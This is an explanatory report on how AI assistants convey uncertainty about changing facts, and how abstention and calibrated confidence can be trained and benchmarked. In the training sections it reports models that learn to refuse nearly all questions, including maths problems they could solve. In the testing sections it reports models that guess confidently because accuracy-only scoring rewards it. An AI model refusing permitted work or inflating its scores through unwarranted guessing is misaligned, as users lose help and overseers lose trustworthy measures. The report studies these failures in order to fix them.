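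The same participants also relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time. If an assistant answers "Keir Starmer" with no date or caveat, users are likely to take that as a confident answer.

Confident mistakes can also make people worse at using later hedges. Zhou and colleagues had new groups play 50 rounds with feedback after each one. In one group, the AI was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, and participants chose correctly in only 86% of the later rounds, when the AI's wording was reliable. In another group, the AI instead hedged five right answers, and participants chose correctly in 98% of the later rounds. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

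### The dispute over numbers and words

One argument for expressing uncertainty in words rather than numbers is that people already do so. *U-Lens* (2026) suggests that this familiarity may make verbal hedges intuitive, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which even experts misread numerical uncertainty.

But people understand the same words differently. Zhou and colleagues found that participants varied widely in how much they relied on phrases that fall between certainty and doubt. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure a pharmacy is open and writes "probably". One user takes that to mean 60% and another 85%. If both want to be at least 75% sure before making the trip, the first will phone the pharmacy and the second will set off. If the assistant had written "70%", both would have phoned, provided they understood what the percentage referred to.

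The best evidence on how to word uncertain numbers comes from research on official statistics. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in Britain, 1,484,000. Some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 with no caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. The range gave readers more information than the verbal caveat and reduced their trust less.

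A field test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website also found no loss of trust when an article added a range to the unemployment rate, giving it as 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 figures for *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, and found that a range might slightly lower trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. Reactions varied in the studies described in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, where between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

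An AI may have little basis for the percentage it attaches to an answer. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations.

Users also disagree about what such a percentage measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight regular AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. Most still preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because percentages seemed more exact.

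The same researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's reply. People initially trusted percentages least and simple labels most, but the gap was small. Lower trust wasn't necessarily a fault, because many of the replies were wrong and the confidence shown was unrelated to whether they were right. Across all the formats that showed confidence, high confidence raised the perceived accuracy of a reply only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale.

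Percentages can even discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. Participants opened the AI's links on about 32% of questions when they saw an uncertainty score for each step of its argument, compared with 56% when they saw no scores. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. Neither these scores nor a single score for the whole reply made participants more accurate. The researchers used the model's scores without selecting for quality, so better-calibrated scores might have helped more.

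The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. A range such as "10,000 to 15,000 aircraft" is in the same units as the answer, whereas users have to work out what "85% confident" means about the answer's reliability. An assistant should therefore usually express uncertainty with a range when the answer is a quantity, and with words and a date when it is a name or a yes or no.

This supports part of OpenAI's default of conversational hedging. Leaving out percentages is reasonable when nobody has checked the model's calibration, but some conversational hedges convey little uncertainty. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, adding "estimated" or "around" to a figure did not make readers see it as less certain. "About 12,000 aircraft" may therefore sound like a rounded count, while "usually 10,000 to 15,000" shows how uncertain the figure is.

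If a developer has measured how often the answers are right, a percentage with an explanation could be more useful than "probably". Microsoft's design guidance allows both "I am 60% confident that..." and "I'm not sure, but it seems..." as hedges. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with the product's users.

### The parts of a good answer

**The best guess should come first**, because the user asked for an answer and may not read further. Any serious doubt belongs in the same sentence, as in "Probably yes". For a quantity, giving the best guess also makes a range easier to accept. Van der Bles and colleagues found that a range alone lowered trust in the figure, but the same range next to a central estimate did not lower it significantly.

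**A date in the answer shows how old the information is.** If the answer is "Keir Starmer, as of April 2026", users who know he has since resigned can update it. The date should be when the information was current, not when the assistant searched for it.

A range shows how far off the guess could be, but readers may not be able to judge whether it is wide. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled a range, readers did not see the figure as noticeably more or less uncertain. An assistant can help by adding what the range means for the user's decision: "The taxi will probably cost £35 to £70, so your £100 should be enough."

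**An uncertain answer should give a specific reason for doubt.** "It may be closed if today is a local holiday" is more useful than "I could be wrong", because the user may know whether it is a holiday. Without a reason, users have to guess why the AI is unsure. In the study by Kim and colleagues, most thought the AI had been unable to answer the question, but a few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human.

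**Telling users where to check lets them resolve the uncertainty themselves.** A hedge alone often doesn't prompt people to look. In the group that saw first-person hedges, participants reported doing their own internet search on 34% of the hedged questions and 23% of the others. Naming a source or giving a phone number saves users the step of working out where to look.

These parts should take a sentence or two, since Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone raises readers' confidence. Many answers don't need all of them. For example, if the assistant has just read a clock, it can give only the time.

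### Why a disclaimer on every answer loses its value

A warning is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose 10 of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 have the same warning, an answer with a warning still has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the user has learned nothing about which answers to check.

Now suppose the assistant warns about only 20 answers, including eight of the wrong ones. Then 40% of the answers with warnings are wrong, as are 2.5% of the others. A user with time to check 20 answers can catch eight errors by checking those with warnings, compared with two on average by choosing at random.

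Hedging every answer can also make users reject correct ones. In the group that saw first-person hedges, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% on questions the AI got right, and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% on questions it got wrong. If those effects held elsewhere, hedging every answer would help only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. Hedging every answer from an assistant that is right 95% of the time would lower users' accuracy by about 2.4 points. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, so the 74% threshold is only a rough guide.

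Chat products display a standing notice that the AI can make mistakes, but Villavicencio and colleagues point out that users often accept wrong answers anyway. A new user may still learn from the notice that the assistant has limits, but it can't replace a warning that the hours listed for this pharmacy are nine months old.

### Four answers about the pharmacy

Suppose a user asks "Is the pharmacy on my street open?" at 5:20 p.m. on a Tuesday in December 2026. The assistant has the time and the user's location, and there is only one pharmacy on the street. A search found nothing newer than a page from March 2026 that lists the pharmacy's weekday hours as 9 a.m. to 6 p.m.

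| Type of answer | Wording | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't tell whether it's open." | Search again, or walk there without knowing the hours. |
| False certainty | "Yes, it's open until 6." | Set off at once, with no reason to phone first. |
| Vague hedge | "It may be open, but hours can vary." | Much the same as after the refusal. |
| Dated estimate with a referral | "Probably yes, until 6 p.m. That's from a March 2026 listing, so the hours may have changed. To be sure, call 020 7946 0018." | Decide whether the trip is worth the risk, hurry if it is, or phone first. |

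The first and third answers waste the listing the assistant found. The second will often turn out right, but it omits the age of the information. If the pharmacy is closed, the assistant may also lose the user's trust. When Warren and colleagues told participants that a chatbot's answer was wrong, trust fell by an average of 1.4 points on a five-point scale. Trust rose by less than half a point when participants learned that the answer was right.

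The fourth answer lets users weigh the risk for themselves. Suppose the chance that the pharmacy is open is 90% and a phone call takes two minutes. A user with a 30-minute round trip would waste three minutes on average by going without calling, so it is slightly better to call. If the round trip is six minutes, the average waste is only 0.6 minutes, so the user may as well go without calling.

### When someone needs medicine tonight

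The same 10% chance of finding the pharmacy closed matters much more if the user needs medicine tonight. Suppose that not getting the medicine would be as bad as losing ten hours. Going there without calling first would then lose the user the equivalent of 60 minutes on average. Even if the assistant were 99% sure the pharmacy was open, the average loss would be six minutes, so the two-minute call would still be worth making.

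The reply should therefore start with the call and put the estimate second:

"Call the pharmacy now on 020 7946 0018 and ask whether it has your medicine. It probably closes at 6 p.m., 40 minutes from now, but that's from a March 2026 listing. If it can't help, contact your local out-of-hours medical service."

The user asked only whether the pharmacy was open, but an open pharmacy that doesn't have the medicine wouldn't help. The assistant should also search for pharmacies that stay open later and include the nearest one, with its phone number and the date of its listing. If going without the medicine could be dangerous, the assistant should begin its answer with how to get urgent medical help.

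The assistant can't count on users to be careful just because health is involved. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information. But participants in their experiment rated medical replies only slightly less accurate than gardening ones. A question about opening hours doesn't look medical, so the user may treat it as an everyday one unless the assistant mentions what is at stake.

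## How can the right mix be trained?

A system prompt can describe a good answer, but a model's habits of declining, estimating and searching come largely from training. The usual training methods need a fixed right answer, which questions about present facts don't have.

### Why live-state questions are hard to train on

The right answer can change between the day someone writes a training example and the day a user asks the question. An example written in June 2026 that gives Keir Starmer as the British prime minister trains the model to give a name that is wrong from July 20 on. Older text adds other outdated names. In an example from *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025), Llama 2 named Yoshihide Suga as Japan's prime minister, although he had left office about a year before the model's cutoff.

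The right response also depends on the current date and the available tools. Soon after its training cutoff, a model can name the prime minister from memory. Seven months later, it should search or, if it has no search tool, give the name it remembers with a date and a warning that it may be outdated. If the training examples leave out the date and the tools, the same question will have several target answers, and the model can't learn when each one applies.

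A model's knowledge can also change during training. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of questions a model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3% between steps 100 and 300 of one training run. A label such as "needs a search" can therefore become outdated before training ends.

### Fine-tuning on examples of declining

An early method taught models to express doubt by example. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set and compared its answers with the answer key. They then fine-tuned the model on the same questions with the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong.

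They scored the model from 0 to 100 on whether it was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On subjects missing from the training set, LLaMA-13B scored 77.3 with their method and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller LLaMA-7B scored slightly lower with their method than with ordinary fine-tuning (74.6 against 78.1). A variant sorted the questions without an answer key, by asking the model each question ten times and marking the half with the most varied answers as unsure.

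Neither version would catch a well-remembered fact that has gone out of date. If the model and the answer key both dated from April 2026, the example naming Starmer would read "I am sure".

Later versions replaced the answer with "I don't know". *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for every training question that a model got wrong in all 256 attempts. After this training on factual questions, the model declined 91.3% of the problems in a school mathematics test on which it had previously scored 83.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions cut the score to 16.3% but caused no refusals. The "I don't know" examples therefore caused the model to refuse mathematics problems, although none of the examples covered mathematics.

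### Rewards that separate right, declined and wrong answers

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model attempts each question several times, software gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Many of the studies in this area use a method called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

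Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely.

If only right answers earn a reward, declining is worth no more than a wrong answer, so the model may as well guess. Wei and colleagues instead gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose the model attempts a question twice, declining once and answering wrongly once. If everything except a right answer gets −1, both attempts have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so declining has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If the second attempt is right, declining has an advantage of −1. The model therefore learns to decline the questions it usually gets wrong and to keep answering the others.

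The table shows average results on four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B, which received retrieved documents with each question.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Reward for right answers only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The model trained with the three-way reward gave about eight fewer right answers per 100 questions than the one rewarded only for right answers, but it also gave 29 fewer wrong ones. In mathematics, it declined only 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right.

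The reward for declining determines how sure the model should be before it answers. If declining scores r points, answering gives a higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. With r = 0.5, that threshold is 75%, the same as with a penalty of c = 3 for wrong answers and no reward for declining. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r on one of the four question sets. The last two columns show the scores with a penalty of 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer.

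| Reward for declining | Answer above | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points at c = 1 | Points at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 31 | −23 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 35 | 3 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their main measure deducts one point for a wrong answer, as their training reward does. If a mistake does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, 0.5 is better. A developer should therefore choose the reward to match the stakes. This is hard for a general assistant, because the same threshold has to apply when the stakes are low, as in the pub quiz, and when they are higher, as in the formal letter.

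### Rewards for honest confidence

A model that states an accurate probability leaves the threshold open. The software around it, or the user, can then apply a different one to each question. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. They used this reward, in which "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

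reward = correct − (q − correct)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard scoring rule for probabilities. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

Suppose the most recent prime minister in a model's training data has a 0.74 chance of still being in office. The table compares an honest statement of that chance with an exaggerated one.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
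|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 1 − 0.26² = 0.9324 | −0.74² = −0.5476 | 0.74 × 0.9324 − 0.26 × 0.5476 = 0.5476 |
| 0.99 | 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999 | −0.99² = −0.9801 | 0.74 × 0.9999 − 0.26 × 0.9801 = 0.4851 |

Exaggerating gains 0.0675 when the name is right but loses 0.4325 when it is wrong. A wrong name is less likely, but the loss is more than six times the gain, so exaggeration costs 0.0625 on average. In general, if p is the true chance:

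expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so understating confidence is penalized as much as overstating it. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic scoring rule also rewards honest probabilities, but it lacks that second property because its penalties have no limit. If Damani and colleagues had used it, a model with a 50% chance of being right would have averaged 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points, but it could have scored 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

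Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. Two-thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. Expected calibration error was 0.37 after training with a reward for correctness alone and 0.03 with the combined reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). Prompting the model trained for correctness alone to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only to 0.34.

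The gain was smaller on six other sets of questions, where the error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 with the correctness reward and 0.21 with the combined reward. An error of 0.21 is still large, and none of the training taught the model to allow for the time since its cutoff. The combined reward could teach this if the answer key were correct for the date stated in each question.

The model writes its confidence as a percentage in a separate field, so a product can turn the number into words before the user sees it. A developer could therefore train with percentages and still follow OpenAI's default of conversational hedging.

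### Abstention on questions about time

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to decline questions about dated facts. Each question came with a long article and asked, for example, who somebody was married to between two given years. Some questions had no valid answer in the article, and the model was supposed to answer those with "No Answer".

They first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on worked examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning. Apart from a bonus for using the right format, the reward was:

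| | The question has an answer | The question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives an answer | 0 to 2 points, depending on how well it matches | 0 |
| Model declines | 0 | 1 |

The trained model gave the exact expected response to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, compared with 40.0% and 30.0% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. But it was poor at deciding when to decline. On the easier set, it declined 123 of the 322 unanswerable questions and 228 of the 2,544 answerable ones.

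Only 12.4% of the training questions for that set were unanswerable. When the researchers raised the share to 50%, the model learned to decline everything. They explain that declining is much simpler to learn than finding an answer. The reward also encouraged declining, because always declining earned 0.5 points per question, and always answering was better only if the model averaged more than 1 point out of 2 on the answerable questions. With the original mix, always declining earned 0.124 points per question, and always answering was better if the model averaged more than about 0.14 on the answerable questions. Neither mix forced the model to learn which questions had answers.

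The training didn't transfer to ordinary reading questions either. Before training, the model declined to answer 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions in one test, but also about 70% of the answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier set, it declined only 11 of the unanswerable questions and four of the answerable ones. A developer who trains a model on historical dates should therefore not expect it to become careful about present facts. The tasks also differ, because an article can show that somebody had divorced by 1965, but a model's memory contains no evidence that a prime minister has resigned since its cutoff.

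### Training a model when to search

Rewarding only right answers teaches a model to search too much. In a training run by Tang and colleagues, the model was searching on almost every question by step 50. Later in the run, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. More searching can also make a model less likely to decline questions it can't answer. When Xie and colleagues raised the limit on searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy stopped improving at a limit of about seven, but it declined fewer unanswerable questions as the limit rose.

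The obvious remedy is to deduct points for each search. Tang and colleagues tried a fixed deduction, but the model began to avoid searches it needed, and training collapsed around step 250. Their own method has the model attempt each question several times with search switched off and several times with it on. If enough attempts succeed without search, every search counts as needless. If only attempts with search succeed, the needless searches are those beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used. The reward is then:

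reward = answer score − α × number of needless searches

Here α is a small penalty applied only to fully correct answers, so a model can't gain by skipping a search and getting the answer wrong. The penalty is used only in the second stage of training, after the model has learned to search well. On seven sets of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question. The most accurate rival method averaged 49.8% with 2.19 searches per question.

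*MetaRAG* (2026) uses training software that can detect when a model answers too early or searches for too long. At each step of a search, the software estimates whether the model believes it can already answer, then compares that belief with what the model does next.

Tang and colleagues' method could teach a model not to search on live-state questions. If the answer key dates from April 2026, the model can name Starmer without searching, so the reward penalizes any search for the prime minister. Users who ask in November then get an old name. The method would work better if the answer key gave the correct answer for each question's date. For a question dated November, the model would answer "Starmer" in every attempt without search and fail, so searching would count as necessary.

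### Blanket refusal and overconfidence

A heavy penalty for mistakes can teach a model to decline everything. At a penalty of c = 9, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, and a small model may seldom be that sure. If it declines in every attempt at a question, all the rewards in the group are equal, so every advantage is zero and training no longer encourages it to answer. *KARL* (2026) tries to prevent this by letting the model explore what it knows before training it to decline, and by updating its estimate of that knowledge throughout.

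Even a tiny reward for declining can have the same effect. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a model to search Wikipedia and gave it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining. The model ended up declining 99.9% of the questions and got none right. GRPO's formula probably contributed, because it divides by the spread of the rewards. Declining therefore gets a large advantage in any group without a right answer, whether it earns 0.05 points or 0.5.

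Fixed rewards caused no such collapse when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of successful searching. They also tested a reward for declining that depends on the question:

reward for declining = 1 − p^γ

Here p is how often the model got that question right before this training, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1 called courage. The software lowers the reward if the model declines more often than expected and raises it if the model declines less often. At the preferred setting, γ = 0.2, answering earns more reward on average than declining once the chance of being right is above about 25%. Wrong answers fell from 43.6% to 27.9%, while right answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

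A threshold of 25% is too low for questions where mistakes do a lot of harm. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the model with that threshold would score about −31 per 100 questions, while one trained with a fixed reward of 0.8 for declining would score about 3. So fixed rewards can work well if the model first learns the task and the reward is set according to how much harm mistakes do.

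Search training also has the opposite problem. *BAPO* (2026) reports that search models trained with reinforcement learning almost never answer "I don't know", even when they lack the answer. To correct this, its method rewards "I don't know" only when the model seems unable to answer the question.

The common practice of training models to produce replies that people rate highly may also encourage overconfidence, because raters who don't know the answer may prefer the reply that sounds surer. The evidence for this is indirect. Yaniv and Foster found that people preferred a narrow range that missed the truth, and Damani and colleagues cite studies in which models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. But Damani and colleagues also cite a study in which models trained on human feedback stated confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. In Wei and colleagues'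 comparison, training from human feedback raised Llama's share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 57.8% without retrieved documents and lowered it from 54.1% to 49.6% with them. To reduce the risk, developers could show raters the true answer, and the date from which it was true, before they rate a reply.

Long reasoning training can also weaken abstention, as AbstentionBench found. When rewards are based on real outcomes, a model that trains on the same questions many times may push its forecasts towards 0% or 100%, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). One likely cause is that it has begun to memorize the outcomes. Stopping the training earlier can help.

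### Learning from dated news

Forecasting researchers have already built much of what a training set for live-state questions would need. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) started with about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025. One model wrote up to three questions about each article, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by July 17, 2025. A second model removed unclear questions and hints that gave away the answer. This left 52,183 of about 745,000 candidate questions.

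During training, the model could read articles from a stored news archive only if they were published at least a month before the answer became known. The researchers avoided live search engines because pages change after publication, and even the order of the results can reveal what happened later. Their reward was Damani and colleagues' confidence formula plus an extra point for a right answer. Rewarding accuracy alone made calibration worse, while using the formula alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions. The trained 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models, and its calibration also improved on unrelated tests.

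In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) also trained a model only on information from before each event and scored its forecasts afterwards. Its Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error halved.

Later information can leak into such data subtly. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, warns about questions like "Will this happen before that date?" If the data contains only settled questions, one that was settled before its deadline probably ended in "yes". *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) checked 1,024 background summaries and found that eight revealed the market price, exactly or approximately. Eight was too few to explain the paper's main result.

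### A proposed training set for live-state questions

A live-state version could turn these forecasts into present-tense questions and ask the model each one several times, with different dates and tools. The table shows five copies of "Who is the UK prime minister?" for a model with a cutoff of April 30, 2026. The percentages assume one change of prime minister every 20 months.

| Stated date | Tools | Best response |
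|---|---|---|
| May 10, 2026 | None | Keir Starmer, as of April 2026, with about 98% confidence. |
| June 25, 2026 | Search of pages up to that date | Starmer, who has resigned. Andy Burnham is likely to take over. |
| November 30, 2026 | None | Starmer, as of April 2026, with about 70% confidence, and a suggestion to check the government's website. |
| November 30, 2026 | Search of pages up to that date | Andy Burnham, who took office on July 20, 2026. |
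| November 30, 2026 | Search that returns an error | The same dated answer as without tools, and a note that the search failed. |

The grading should depend on the information available to the model. If it had a working search tool and the archive contained the answer, a wrong name should count as a mistake. Without tools, it had no access to the fact that Burnham had taken office, so the reward should depend on whether its confidence was reasonable. Nobody has to calculate the 70% in advance, because over hundreds of different offices, the squared-error reward is highest for a model whose confidence matches how often the old names are still right. With only a few offices, the model might learn those particular changes instead.

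The same reward can teach the model when to search. Suppose an office changes hands every five years on average, a search is right 97% of the time, and the reward deducts 0.05 points for each search. Searching then earns a well-calibrated model 0.97² − 0.05 = 0.89 points on average. Two months after the model's cutoff, the remembered name has a 97% chance of being right and earns 0.94 points on average, so answering from memory is slightly better. After seven months, with the same question and tools, the chance is 89% and the average is 0.79 points, so the model should search.

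Reinforcement learning is better for training this mix than fine-tuning on example answers. If Burnham has replaced Starmer as prime minister since the model's cutoff, an example that names Burnham would teach the model the new name, which amounts to moving its cutoff. With reinforcement learning, the model would learn only that "Starmer" was wrong.

The model might still learn to repeat the date without using it. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, only one of eight models used verb tenses that matched the new year after fine-tuning on examples with altered years. Directly editing the models' parameters could shift either the tenses or the year they stated, but no edit shifted both. Those experiments didn't reward the models for using the date to answer correctly, so training that does might work better.

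| Part of the training set | Status |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers from dated news | Tried by Chandak and colleagues, without numerical answers |
| Reading limited to pages from before a set date | Tried, with some leaks |
| Scoring confidence against real outcomes | Tried by Turtel and colleagues, among others |
| Same question with search on and off | Tried by Tang and colleagues, on standard factual questions |
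| Different stated dates and different tools for the same question | Proposal |
| Rewards for dating an answer, giving a useful range or naming a good source | Proposal |

The proposed parts would need their own checks. For estimates of prices and aircraft counts, for example, training needs to reward narrow ranges that contain the true value, since rewarding any range that contains it would favor ranges too wide to use. The questions would also become less useful as newer models learned the answers in training, so a developer would have to rebuild the set from recent news for each new training cutoff.

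## How can the right mix be tested?

Developers compare versions of a model by their test scores, so a badly designed test can undo good training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most popular tests are badly designed because they give no credit for "I don't know".

### Why most tests reward guessing

The usual scoring gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so a wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know". Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses when it doesn't know the answer scores higher on average. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever a search finds nothing conclusive.

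Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when told always to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini moved slightly ahead when the prompt told both models to guess, so its lower score came from declining to answer rather than from less knowledge. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

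The same researchers reviewed ten influential tests, using leaderboards from mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a judge rates replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a reply with invented facts could score 5 or 6.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t and the scoring rule in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 at t = 0.75. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Under Chow's rule, answering then raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t.

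If a tester deducts points for wrong answers without announcing the penalty, a cautious model will outscore a bold one only when the penalty is harsh. When the question states the penalty, one model can do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it declines to answer.

The 2026 study tried this on four leading models of the time. Its safeguard had each model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

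Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks whether the pharmacy is open doesn't add that a wrong answer loses three points. Stating a threshold tests whether a model can adjust its caution on request, but not whether it would infer from "I need medicine tonight" that it should be more careful. The three outcomes also don't clearly cover a dated answer such as "Keir Starmer, as of April 2026".

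The wording of the rule may also affect a model's behavior more than the number in it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold t at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The threshold had little effect even when the prompt gave the models the probability that their answer was right.

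The four larger models in the 2026 study declined more often as the threshold rose, so Moon's result may not apply to them. His result still shows that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is weighing the stakes. A better check is to ask the same question at several thresholds, because a model with steady beliefs should never decline at 50% and then answer at 90%.

Training can make a small model follow a stated confidence target, at least roughly. In an earlier attempt by other researchers, the model did not respond to its targets. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the step in GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a model declines once and answers wrongly once, the two advantages are +1 and −1 whether the wrong answer lost 1 point or 9, so the size of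 the penalty has no effect. Without that division, and with rewards scaled to keep training stable, a 4-billion-parameter model declined about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and 49% at a target of 90%. Between those targets, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of 90%.

Test makers have adopted penalties for wrong answers more readily than stated targets. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Artificial Analysis scores its AA-Omniscience test the same way. According to Raschka, a machine-learning writer, version 5.0 of the firm's Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate.

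Those weights are enough to discourage wild guesses. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's October results, one more right answer per 100 questions would add about 0.09 points to the index, and one more wrong answer would subtract about 0.12. Guessing would therefore raise the model's expected score only if its chance of being right were above 58%. But this test is one of nine in the index, and a model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't stated in the question.

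### Keeping up with a changing world

Any test of present facts also needs an answer key that is correct on the day of the test. In FreshQA, a set of questions by Vu and colleagues, the questions stay fixed and people update the answers.

Fixed questions have become easier for models to answer from memory. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, ran recent models on FreshQA without internet access, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3%. Even on the fast-changing questions, it scored 46.8%. So a high score with search switched on may depend heavily on memory. FreshQA also doesn't measure whether a model knows which of its remembered answers are likely to be out of date.

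*RealTime QA* (2022) instead announced new questions every week. It got them from news quizzes, about 30 a week according to *OKBench* (2025), a system that generates tests automatically. The questions are in English and lean towards American and British news, and a weekly schedule can't test facts that change by the hour. The schedule also takes effort to keep up, and *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of tests for invented answers, used FreshQA instead because FreshQA was maintained more regularly.

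*LiveNewsBench* automates the work by having a model write questions from clusters of recent news articles and checking the answers in a second pass. The test set covers only the latest two months of news, and a person approved 200 of its questions. Building one release cost about $700. Without internet access, the leading models scored 10% to 21.5% on the approved questions, so most of a high score must come from searching. However, Zhang and colleagues left out any question whose answer might change later, so the test can include a question about what happened at a summit in November but not "Who is the prime minister?" The main score is accuracy, so an honest "I couldn't find this" gets no credit.

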